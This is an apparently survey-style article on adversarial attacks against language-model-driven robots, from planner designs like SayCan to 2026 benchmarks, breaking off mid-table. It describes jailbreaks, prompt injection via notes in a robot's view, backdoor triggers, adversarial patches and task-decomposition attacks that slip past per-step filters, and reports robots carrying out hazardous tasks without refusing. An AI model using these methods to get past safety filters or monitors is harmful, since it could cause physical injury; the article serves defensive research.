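# Adversarial Robustness of Robots and Other Embodied Agents Driven by Language Models

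## How robots plan with language models and how they are attacked

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated environment, such as a robot arm on a workbench or a household robot in a simulator. Since about 2022, engineers have built many of these agents around a planner, a large language model that turns everyday requests into steps the agent can carry out. People can attack such an agent through the instructions they give it, through text and objects they place in view of its cameras, or by corrupting the model before it is installed. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour stays safe and authorised under attack.

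The subject overlaps with chatbot security, but what counts as harm is different. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the University of Sydney, gives the example of an order to move forward, which is harmless in an open room but catastrophic beside a cliff or a person. A filter given only the words of the order cannot tell these cases apart.

### One request through the loop

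*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with a system called SayCan. If someone spills a drink in a kitchen and asks a robot for help, a language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner even though the robot doesn't have one. SayCan therefore restricts the planner to a fixed set of primitive actions, the smallest commands a robot accepts from its planner. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 of these, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table", and trained control software to carry them out.

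At each step SayCan gives every item on the menu a score, which is the product of two probabilities:

score = p(the action is a useful next step, given the request and the steps so far) × p(the action succeeds, given the current state)

SayCan scores each action on a menu by multiplying two numbers. The language model supplies the first, which is how likely the action is to be a useful next step. A value function supplies the second, which is a learned estimate of how likely the action is to work given the robot's current camera view. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. No sponge is in view, so the value function gives picking up 0.1 and finding 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds the chosen step to the language model's prompt and scores the menu again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.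 When asked to help with a spill, SayCan chose to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop. Dividing a goal into smaller steps in this way is called task decomposition.

Ahn and colleagues tested their robot on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, human raters judged the plan correct 84% of the time and the finished job correct 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. So about a fifth of all requests there failed despite a correct plan, even without an attack. Like everything else from before 2025, these results help explain the design but are weak evidence of how well current robots perform.

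SayCan's language model received no report when an action failed, for example if the sponge slipped out of the gripper. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) feeds the planner short text reports after each action on whether it worked, which objects are in view, and how a person answered any question from the planner. The planner can then repeat the step or revise the plan. Over 120 kitchen trials, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks, a version with success reports 48.7%, and a version that also received object lists 60.4%. Much of the difference came from trials in which the experimenters forced an action to fail. On drawer tasks, this interference cut SayCan's success rate from 83.3% to zero, while both versions with feedback completed 44.4%. People typed in the object lists in the kitchen trials, so the 60.4% figure assumes better perception than the robot had.

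In the basic loop, the planner takes an instruction and a description of the scene and produces a list of steps. The robot matches these steps to primitive actions, executes them, and reports the results to the planner, which may change the plan. These reports matter as much for security as the first instruction, because the planner generally treats them as true. Huang and colleagues at Google noted that a false report of success misleads the system, though they were considering only sensor mistakes.

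Two other designs from the same year replaced the list of steps with a program. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write short pieces of Python that call perception and motor functions directly. Their example is a request to move a can a bit to the right. A planner that picks from a menu would need a ready-made skill for this, but a program can read the gripper's position, add a small offset and move there. It can also set speeds and repeat a movement until an object comes into view. This flexibility lets a planner make a robot do more things, including harmful ones. Before running the code, the system checked it for import statements and a few risky Python calls, which protects the computer but doesn't limit where the arm moves.

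*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) constrained the planner more tightly. Its prompt opens like a program file, with a list of the robot's actions and the objects in the room, and the model completes the program. The generated plan contains assertions, which check the state of the world and specify what to do if a check fails. In a plan to microwave salmon, the program checks that the robot is close to the salmon before grabbing it, and sends the robot to find it if not. It also checks that the microwave is open before the robot puts the salmon in. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, GPT-3 with this prompt produced plans in which 84% of the actions could be executed, but only 34% of the runs met every condition of the goal. Singh and colleagues left the assertions out when they used a physical arm, citing real-world uncertainty.

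Both lines of work continue. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes newer systems that combine code generation, execution and monitoring in one persistent loop. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck, because code is discrete and symbolic while contact, calibration and motion are continuous and noisy.

### The systems of 2026

Google DeepMind's current robots use a loop recognisably derived from the 2022 one. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner, released on 30 July 2026, to which developers attach lower-level controls as tools, such as a navigation command or a second model that produces movements. The planner receives continuous video, estimates progress on each step, and can retry a failed step without restarting the job. In one demonstration, it operates Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot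 Spot to fetch a snack on request.

Feedback remains the weak part. Hansen and Xu's team had the planner sort video frames into five bands of progress. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, which they report is better than competing models, but it scored 91.3% at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring.

The second model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes how the planner observes the room, works out the steps, sends each one to the VLA and tracks the result, over jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. From one instruction, the VLA walks Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to a table, picks up a watering can and places it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The planner also handles safety,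 such as stopping the robot when a person comes too close, which makes it a more valuable target. A newer VLA followed on 10 November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable.

Many humanoid robots have this two-model layout, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). General-purpose models can also control robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September test in which a group called Robocurve used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to control real two-armed robots.

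### Models that may show no plan

A VLA can also run without a planner above it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as the conditional probability of each possible movement, given the instruction, the images so far and, where the model uses them, the robot's past and current joint positions. A vision encoder converts the image into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Some decoders output a chunk of future movements from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother and means the robot takes new observations less often.

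RT-2 followed SayCan and Code as Policies, and treated robot actions as words in the language model's vocabulary. Later models include OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters and which anyone can download, and π0.5, which generates fast continuous motion for dexterous work. When told about the spilled drink, any of these three models may start moving the arm without first writing out a step such as "find a sponge".

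With a layered robot, a supervisor or a piece of software can inspect the plan before anything moves. How much this improves security depends on what the individual steps reveal about the goal. An end-to-end VLA offers fewer places to run such a check. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, that when there is no plan in words, the action output may be the only point where anyone can enforce a rule.

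VLAs and paired systems differ only in degree in how much of their planning an overseer can read. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported at the launch of Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA, that it writes out reasoning steps before it acts. This reasoning helps an overseer only to the extent that the robot's movements follow it. In a paired system, an overseer can read the plan down to steps such as "pick up the sponge", but not the path the hand will take.

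### Deliberate attack and ordinary error

Reliability is how often a robot does the right thing, averaged over the requests and kitchens it normally encounters. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within the limits set by a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A robot may handle 99 of 100 ordinary kitchens correctly and still fail every time against an attacker who has found the hundredth kitchen and can recreate it.

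The same physical accident can belong to either category. Liu and colleagues compare a robot whose vision misses an obstacle by chance with a robot whose vision misses it because somebody put up a pattern designed to hide it. The collision is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because an attacker will adapt to whatever the engineers do next.

Attackers can exploit a robot's ordinary fragility. The Sydney survey by Huang and colleagues cites evidence that a harmless change of wording, such as "grab" instead of "pick up" for the same ball, can make a robot behave differently, although language models cope well with such changes in plain text tasks. This is a reliability problem, but it becomes a robustness problem once someone searches for a wording that produces a dangerous movement. In the older Inner Monologue trials, people forced actions to fail. The paper calls these disturbances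 adversarial, but nobody was searching for one that would make the robot cause harm, so the results measure how well the robot recovers from failed actions.

### Four attacks on the same request

Suppose the drink has spilled next to a live power strip, and the robot's rules forbid putting anything wet on electrical equipment. An attacker wants the robot to put the wet sponge on the strip.

A jailbreak is an instruction worded to make a model do what its safety training or rules should prevent. The attacker is the person giving the instruction, or someone who has taken that person's place. The planner might refuse a plain request to put the sponge on the strip, but its refusal depends on the wording, so the attacker looks for a version it will obey. Huang and colleagues in Sydney note that, to work on a robot, a jailbreak must also produce a valid series of commands for that particular machine,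 and that many jailbreaks made for chatbots fail because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as a command. The user is honest and makes the ordinary request about the spill, but someone has left a printed note on the counter, and its text enters the planner along with the rest of the scene. The camera captures every word correctly, but the system fails to separate information about the room from orders from the person in charge. A harmless-looking sentence can do the damage, so a filter for malicious language may miss it.

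A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model or in the examples that guide it before the robot is deployed, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a kitchen robot might clean up spills correctly for months, then produce a plan that ends at the power strip when a certain object is on the counter. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to training data, to a model file that others download, or to the worked examples in the planner's prompt. Good test scores are little evidence that a model has no backdoor because, as Liu and colleagues point out, backdoor designers specifically optimise for normal performance when the trigger is absent.

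The last attack targets the robot's vision. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern designed to make a vision model err. A patch stuck to the power strip might cause the object detector to label the strip as a sponge tray. The user is honest and the planner works correctly, so a person who checked the plan, "put the sponge in the tray", would approve it. If the robot uses a VLA with no separate detector, the patch can directly change the robot's movements.

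The note and the patch are easy to confuse because both may be a piece of paper on a counter. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by where the first corruption occurs. The robot reads the note correctly but gives it authority it should not have, whereas it misreads the patch. Better vision would therefore help against the patch but could make the note more effective. Real attacks may combine several of these methods, as when a visible object triggers a backdoor.

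### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. Under the Sydney survey's definitions, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and can only speak or type to the robot. A grey-box attacker knows some parts, perhaps which language model does the planning and which commands it can issue, but not the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

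In the spill example, a black-box attacker tries one wording after another and watches what the robot does. A grey-box attacker who knows the command list can aim for a plan that this robot will accept. A white-box attacker can compute how a small change to an image would shift the model's output, and use that to design a patch instead of finding one by trial and error.

Papers use these terms differently. Liu and colleagues let a black-box attacker rearrange objects in the room as well as speak, and they add a system-level attacker who can reach the robot's internal messages, network or passwords. They also treat physical closeness separately, which seems right because an attacker who knows all the weights still has to get the sticker onto the power strip, and the sticker has to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera sees it.

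Huang and colleagues call white-box attacks the most potent and the least practical, because they require an insider or a leak. The need for inside access applies to closed commercial models, but much less to a robot that runs an openly published model such as OpenVLA, since anyone can download the weights and only the surrounding hardware and software remain unknown.

### From a missed refusal to a harmful result

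Papers on these attacks often report a single success rate, but the term covers several different things, which can be separated into three measures. The bypass rate is the share of attack attempts that get past both the model's own refusals and any guardrail, a separate check that can block or correct an instruction, a plan or an action. Some papers call this the attack success rate. The execution rate is the share of successful bypasses that produce the intended physical result. Some papers call this the task success rate. The hazard success rate is the share of all attempts that end in the harmful physical state.

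Take two imaginary robots and 100 attempts on each to get the wet sponge onto the power strip.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that got past refusals and guardrails | 80 | 50 |
| Attempts that ended with the sponge on the strip | 20 | 40 |
| Bypass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Execution rate | 25% | 80% |
| Hazard success rate | 20% | 40% |

Robot A's planner accepted 80 attempts, but 60 of them failed. Perhaps 30 failed because the plan was muddled and never led to the strip, 20 because the plan called for an action the robot does not have, and 10 because the sponge fell on the floor. Robot B refuses far more often but is twice as dangerous, because it carries out physical actions more reliably. Comparing only the bypass rates would wrongly suggest that Robot B is safer.

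The hazard success rate equals the bypass rate times the execution rate when the attacker's intended result is the harmful state itself, as it is here. In other cases the product can be misleading, because a robot can fail at the attacker's task and still hurt someone. For example, it might set out for the power strip and knock a glass onto a person's foot.

Liu and colleagues recommend measuring both the share of all attempts in which the plan meets the attacker's goal and the share in which the final state of the world does. For Robot A these would be 50% and 20%. Their planning measure is stricter than the bypass rate, since a muddled plan counts as a bypass but does not meet the goal. They conclude that treating a missing refusal as a physical success systematically overstates the risk. SayCan shows how wide the gap between planning and execution can be, even with harmless requests. Its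 plans were correct for all 21 requests that involved drawers, but the robot completed only a third of them.

A high bypass rate is still unacceptable. Robot A is safe largely because it is clumsy, and a better gripper or a better VLA would remove that protection without any change to the planner. But the number of refusals does not show how many trials ended in harm. In the Robocurve test, Popular AI reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials with hazardous tasks. No explicit refusal stopped the other 278, but how many of those ended in the harmful state depends on the arms as much as on the models.

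## Theory: why dividing a task into steps changes its security

A guardrail on a robot with a planner can check the user's request, the finished plan, or each step just before the robot carries it out. The choice matters because a harmful task may be divided into steps that each look harmless. Dividing the task also helps the defender, because it produces a readable plan before the robot moves.

### Three attacks on the steps

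Suppose an attacker wants a kitchen robot to run a microwave with a metal spoon inside, which can cause sparks and start a fire. An attack on task decomposition could mean three different things in this case.

A malicious user can split a harmful request into ordinary chores and ask the robot for them one at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which concerns software agents, calls this a decomposition attack, in which each piece would pass a filter on its own. The robot's planner and camera work as designed.

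The attacker can also leave an honest user's request for reheated soup unchanged and corrupt something the planner relies on, such as a worked example in its prompt, a note on the counter or the record of what is inside the microwave. The planner then produces the bad steps itself. Liu and colleagues point out that a planner working from a forged record can follow the user's request faithfully and still produce a wrong plan.

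An attacker can also alter the steps on their way to the software that executes them, without attacking the planner. For example, if the plan includes "take the spoon out of the bowl", the attacker could delete that message before it reaches the arm. A person who checks the plan would then approve a step that the robot never performs. Liu and colleagues place this kind of tampering in the action interface or in the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts.

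They identify the entry point by where the first corruption occurs, so planning counts only when someone directly changes the goal or the division into steps. This rule helps in choosing a defence. For example, authenticating the messages between planner and arm would expose the tampering but would not stop an attacker who asks for the chores in person.

### The step-filter argument

An attacker who asks for ordinary chores is counting on a filter that looks at one step at a time. The argument that the attack gets through has three premises:

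1. The filter judges each step alone, so its answer depends only on the words of that step.
2. The filter never blocks a step that occurs in some legitimate task.
3. Every step in the harmful sequence occurs in some legitimate task.

If L is the set of steps that occur in legitimate tasks and f is the filter, premise 2 means that f(a) = pass for every a in L. The filter therefore passes every step of a harmful sequence a₁, …, aₙ drawn entirely from L. The logic is trivial, so the conclusion's relevance depends on how well the premises describe real filters and real harms.

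For the microwave, the attacker might ask the robot to put the metal spoon in the soup bowl, put the bowl in the microwave and press start. People put spoons in bowls when they serve soup, and put bowls in microwaves when they reheat it. No step mentions both metal and the microwave. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Toshiba's Cambridge laboratory, includes hazards of this kind, with a metal spoon inside a harmless bowl. If a step were instead worded "Put the spoon in the microwave", a filter could block it and rarely interfere with legitimate tasks, because almost none of them include that instruction.

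A designer could give up premise 2 and block "press start" as well, but then the robot could never reheat anything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that a deployer can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic. In practice, premise 2 is a matter of degree, and attackers can look for steps that are too common to block.

Premise 3 fails for some harms, since swinging a knife at a person is not part of any ordinary chore. It holds more often than one might expect on a robot like SayCan, because any harm the robot does by following its planner must come from a fixed set of 551 actions, all of which have ordinary uses.

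### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The argument predates language-model robots. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made it for text models under the name "Mosaic Prompts". The paper represents a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. If the attacker requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can only confirm that each piece is permitted. The argument depends on what information the filter receives, so newer models don't overturn it.

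Glukhov and colleagues concede that the attacker must already know S. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet is no help to someone who needs the finished text to put the letters in order. An attacker using a robot still has to know which chores to request, but the effects of those chores combine physically, without the attacker having to assemble them. In a footnote, Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a version in which several robots each perform an innocent part of a poisoning.

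Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof with three elements. Let u₁ be "metal is in the chamber", u₂ "the microwave is running" and f the forbidden result, sparks. One rule connects them: u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that follows from it under the rules:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

So two sets can each be safe while their union is not. Spera grants that this is not new, since security engineers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. Such joint conditions are common in software. Spera found them in 42.6% of recorded runs in which agents used several tools, but most of them are harmless.

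Spera's model fits a robot imperfectly because it assumes that a system never loses a capability once it has it. Under that assumption, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a similar result for software skills: if every possible ordering of the combined capabilities is safe, each skill is safe alone, but skills that are safe alone can be unsafe together. A robot's plan, however, can be safe as a whole and still contain a step that is unsafe alone. "Take the spoon out, then press start" is safe, but "press start" is unsafe if the spoon has not been taken out. An attacker can therefore cause harm by removing a step as well as by adding one.

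*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker with access to several models. At each turn, the attacker reads the transcript so far, chooses a model and sends it a prompt. The attacker wins if an output passes a test for the harmful product within a fixed number of rounds. In one experiment, the goal was working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused such requests, and Llama 2 70B usually couldn't write the program. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then edited it, a GPT-4 grader judged the attack successful in 43% of 300 cases. Claude alone never succeeded, and Llama alone reached about 3% even when it did both halves of the divided task.

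Dividing the task was thus almost useless without the second model, at least for that pair. With Mistral 7B alone, dividing the task lowered the success rate from 24% to 17%. These models are obsolete and the experiments involved code, text and images, so the percentages are weak evidence about robots today. Later work, including the DecompBench benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), has extended the question to agents that use tools. The attacker in the code experiment also gave the malicious part to a model that would not refuse, whereas a robot has to carry out every physical step itself, including the one that does the damage.

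### The same step in a different room

A filter that checks steps one at a time is weak because whether a step causes physical harm usually depends on the state in which the robot takes it. Let h(s, a) be 1 if action a causes harm in state s, and 0 otherwise. If a is "move forward", an example from Huang and colleagues in Sydney, h is 0 in an open room and 1 at the top of a staircase. A filter that receives only a cannot distinguish these cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

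Suppose one such order in a thousand comes when the robot is at the stair. A filter that always passes the order allows one fall per thousand orders, and a filter that always blocks it causes 999 needless stops. A designer who cares about average reliability might pass the order, but an attacker can then wait until the robot is at the stair to give it.

Farag and colleagues built their benchmark around this dependence. They specify each hazard by an action, the kinds of object involved and the properties that make the action dangerous, so wiping a stove burner is dangerous only when the burner is hot. They gave nine models 1,000 pairs of an action and a written scene, half of them dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the dangerous actions, though it also flagged some safe ones, and Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of all pairs correctly. A model with an accurate description of the scene can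 therefore make many of the judgements that a step filter cannot. The descriptions in this test were complete and true, but an attacker would try to make them incomplete or false.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Shandong University, goes further and argues that checks before execution are "fundamentally insufficient" because small differences in pose, contact or material can make a safe action hazardous. That seems right for a grasp that depends on friction nobody has measured, but too strong for the microwave, where a check just before the button press only has to establish whether there is metal inside.

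### What the filter needs to see

Once the filter receives the current scene, premise 1 is false. The filter can then let the robot load the microwave but stop it from pressing start. Several papers include rules of this kind. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) classes any microwave as dangerous if it is on and contains an object of unknown material. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) makes the start action unavailable to the planner while metal is inside, and *IS-Bench* (2025) places a materials check just before the robot switches the microwave on.

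These rules fail if the camera can't see the spoon under the soup. A check can use a record of earlier steps to detect that the robot put the spoon there, but the record doesn't help if a person left the spoon there before the robot arrived. *StepGuard* (2026), which protects software agents, gives such a check four inputs, (u, T, Hₜ, aₜ): the user's request, the available tools, the actions and observations so far, and the action the agent now proposes. A check that relates the steps to one another may also detect their purpose, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*.

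The filter can also predict an action's consequences. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) borrows a design for this from control engineering. A monitor scores the proposed action in the current state, and if the score is too low, a fallback policy supplies a safer action. Robots need the fallback more than chatbots do, because a robot that refuses to continue while holding a pan of hot oil is not safe.

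A check that looks only one step ahead can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. Suppose a robot rolls towards a stair at v = 1 metre per second and can brake at b = 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) = 1 metre to stop. At 0.8 metres from the edge, it is still on level floor and will be a moment later, but it can no longer stop in time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that outside the largest set of states in which a controller can keep the system safe, no policy can guarantee safety for all time. Some predictive filters therefore check that each command leaves a workable backup path to a safe state, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains. These filters depend on fresh state estimates, so an attacker who can falsify the estimates can defeat them.

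In the microwave example, the robot has a backup until the last step. When the spoon is inside and the power is still off, it can simply not press the button. The filter can prevent the harm at that point without working out what the attacker wants.

### Steps that arrive in separate messages

The chores might instead arrive in three messages, perhaps on different days or from different accounts. If the guard starts a new record with each message and can't see the room, premise 1 is in effect true again. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examined the equivalent problem for text models. Detectors that read single prompts missed its decomposition attack, while "stateful defenses", which follow a user's stream of requests, showed promise. More history isn't always enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a study of coding agents in which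 only a monitor that tracked suspicious build-up caught a covert task.

A robot has an advantage over a chatbot here because the effects of earlier steps remain in the room between messages. The spoon is still in the microwave the next day, and a filter that inspects the scene before the robot presses start can detect it without a record of who put it there. The advantage disappears when the evidence can't be identified by sight, such as a colourless liquid in a jug, or is in a room the robot has not looked at.

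### Success and false alarms over ten steps

Every added step is another chance to fail. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This limits attackers as well as honest users. Suppose a three-step version of an attack gets past the filter 40% of the time and a ten-step version 60% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the chance that the robot completes every step gives overall success rates of about 34% and 36%, so the 20-point increase in bypass rate raises overall success by less than two points.

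The same arithmetic raises the false-alarm rate of a filter that checks every step. If it wrongly stops 5% of safe steps, it stops 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of safe ten-step tasks. To stop only 5% of those tasks, it must stop only about 0.5% of safe steps. If the filter cannot tell an attack's steps from safe ones, it also stops about 40% of ten-step attacks. An attacker with three independent tries would then get past it at least once 94% of the time.

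It is convenient to assume that steps succeed or fail independently, but without that assumption, success rates for single steps guarantee much less about the whole task. The table shows how often a whole task succeeds when each step works 95% of the time. Tasks in CAPSafe average about 22 steps.

| Steps | All succeed, if independent | Possible range without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% to 95% |
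| 10 | 60% | 50% to 95% |
| 22 | 32% | 0% to 95% |

The top of the range applies if all failures have one cause, such as bad light that ruins every step on one day in twenty. The bottom applies if each failure spoils a different attempt. If the robot notices every failure and can retry the step once, with an independent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and all ten steps succeed about 97.5% of the time. But a filter may repeat its mistakes, stopping the same harmless step every day, so that every microwave job fails for some users and none fail for others. Attackers also deliberately make outcomes less independent by choosing steps they have already seen pass.

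*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for a shield, a filter that limits which actions a system may choose. If each step carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the risk at each step is at most λ whatever happened before. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and never gets "stuck" in a safe state with no safe action left.

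Compounding also matters for a second result from Farag and colleagues. They asked the same nine models to write complete plans for 243 household jobs, in scenes averaging 12 potential hazards, and ran the plans in a text simulator. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 78% of its plans both safe and successful. They conclude that models recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to apply safety rules over long sequences.

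Part of that gap may come from small error rates compounding across hazards. A model that catches 99.2% of hazards would avoid twelve independent ones 91% of the time, and 85% of Gemini's plans triggered no hazard when the model reviewed them first. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 73%, and the measured figure was 70%. For GPT-4.1, it gives 5% against a measured 60%, so the twelve hazards can't be treated as independent tests there. One reason may be that some plans never encounter every hazard in the scene, for instance because they use a different plate. These figures are out of date because the models are from 2025, but evaluations of newer models will also need to separate compounding from poor reasoning.

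### One wrong action changes the next observation

In a closed loop the steps are not separate draws, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Liu and colleagues write the loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

At each step t, the agent uses the user's task u, the stored context mₜ and the observation oₜ to produce a description of the world sₜ, internal reasoning hₜ, a plan pₜ and an action aₜ. The action changes the robot's state r and the environment x, and the next observation comes from the changed environment.

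In a toy model of this, each pass multiplies the robot's position error by a constant g. With g = 1.2, an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 6 centimetres in ten passes. With g = 0.8, it shrinks to about 1 millimetre. No real robot has a constant g, but feedback can increase or reduce errors. Feedback helped in the Inner Monologue trials because reports of failure let the planner repeat a step. Ma and colleagues stress the growth of errors, observing that perception, planning and control modules rarely share uncertainty estimates, so a robot often acts on doubtful estimates as if they were reliable. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cascade, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions.

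An attacker may need only one false observation at the right moment, because the robot's later actions build on it. But as errors grow, the outcome also becomes harder to control, and the robot may end up doing something other than what the attacker intended.

Information is also lost between the layers, according to Ma and colleagues. Suppose the user warns that there may be a spoon in the soup. The step "put the bowl in the microwave" omits the warning, and the arm controller receives only a path to follow. The controller can still help to start a fire even if it follows that path accurately and touches nothing it shouldn't.

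### Inspecting the plan before anything moves

An explicit plan also helps the defender, because a guard can read all the steps together and block the microwave plan before the robot touches the spoon. Liu and colleagues describe the plan as a natural "security checkpoint" between the language model and the physical controls. They warn that if the executor trusts the plan by default, attacks on the prompt, the state and the robot's perception all converge at the plan.

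Inspection can also repair a plan. *SafetyALFRED* adds the removal of hazards to the goal and gives the problem to a conventional planning program, which must find a sequence that takes the metal out before the microwave starts. Persuasive wording has no effect on this program because it works from formal rules, but it only accounts for hazards that somebody wrote down.

Language models have had mixed results when reviewing their own plans. When Farag and colleagues had each model look for hazards and revise its plan before execution, the share of Gemini's plans that triggered no hazard rose from 79% to 85%. For GPT-5-mini, that share rose from 61% to 70%, but the share that completed the job fell from 80% to 61%. Fewer of its plans were both safe and successful after the review.

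A guard's ability to catch a harmful step depends heavily on who divided the task. If the user asked for hot soup and the planner wrote the steps, the guard can compare the steps with the request and flag one that adds a metal spoon. If an attacker sends only the steps, the guard has no stated goal to compare them with. A similar problem can arise when several agents share a job and each sees only its own part. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studies the resulting loss of safety in agents that operate computers.

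The guard may also have no complete plan to inspect. SayCan chooses one step at a time, so the arm is already moving before the later steps exist. If a planner revises its plan, the guard must inspect it again after each revision. The guard must also confirm that the arm receives the steps it approved, or an attacker can delete one after approval. It also needs a source of information that the planner does not share. If both rely on the same forged record showing that a microwave is empty, both will approve the plan.

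## Experiments with harmful instructions given whole

The simplest attack on a planner is to ask for the harmful result in a single request. Judging how well this works requires comparing it with how the same systems behave without an attack, because planners can also write dangerous plans for honest users, and robots can fail ordinary tasks when someone rewords the instruction slightly.

### Changing a word

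A University of Maryland study, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* by Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, measured how small changes to instructions or images affect two robot systems built on language models. The changes reduced task success across several manipulation tasks by 22.2% in one system and 14.6% in the other. These figures include all failures, most of which may have been harmless.

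Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that small changes in wording can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. They tested two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Their version of π0 had been trained on reworded instructions to prevent this problem, yet its success rate on one task fell from 69% to 8% when they left out the word "purple" before "eggplant". These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui searched for large differences, but a fall from 100% to 2% over 50 room layouts is not chance.

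They also tried long, convoluted versions of ordinary requests. On tasks from π0.5's own training, these cut success from 97% to 47%. On unfamiliar tasks, the model succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted, which suggests that wording affects its performance mainly on tasks it was trained on. Still, a search for the best wording raised success on the unfamiliar tasks to 66%.

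This sensitivity complicates jailbreaks. Rewording a request to get it past a refusal may also make the robot carry it out badly, so the bypass rate could go up while the execution rate goes down. This probably matters most for a VLA that takes the attacker's words directly, because a planner writes its own steps in its own words however the request is worded.

### Dangerous plans for honest users

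Suppose someone tells a robot to put down the knife because a child is nearby. The request is harmless, and a filter should let it through. The robot could obey by leaving the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or by putting it in a drawer.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 such tasks. The scenarios come from household-robot datasets, a database of social norms and records of injuries treated in US emergency departments. Each task is written in a formal planning language and lists the objects, the current facts, and the conditions and effects of every action. The planner is given facts such as "a child is near the table", but is not told which actions are dangerous.

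A program then runs the plan and keeps a danger counter d. Action aᵢ adds an amount δ to the counter if its danger condition holds in the state just before it:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ(aᵢ) if the danger condition of aᵢ holds in state sᵢ₋₁, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Because the check is logical, the same plan always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model judges the plan.

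The benchmark measures a model's ability to plan separately from its tendency to avoid danger. Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal, safely or not. Safety (S) is the share on which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger. Safety intention (SI) is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they work. To compute SI, the program treats the conditions for each action as met and counts the dangers that would follow. The table gives results for some of the 23 models on the 1,044 hardest tasks.

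| Model | Plans that reach the goal (F) | Share of those that are safe (S/F) | Safety intention (SI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
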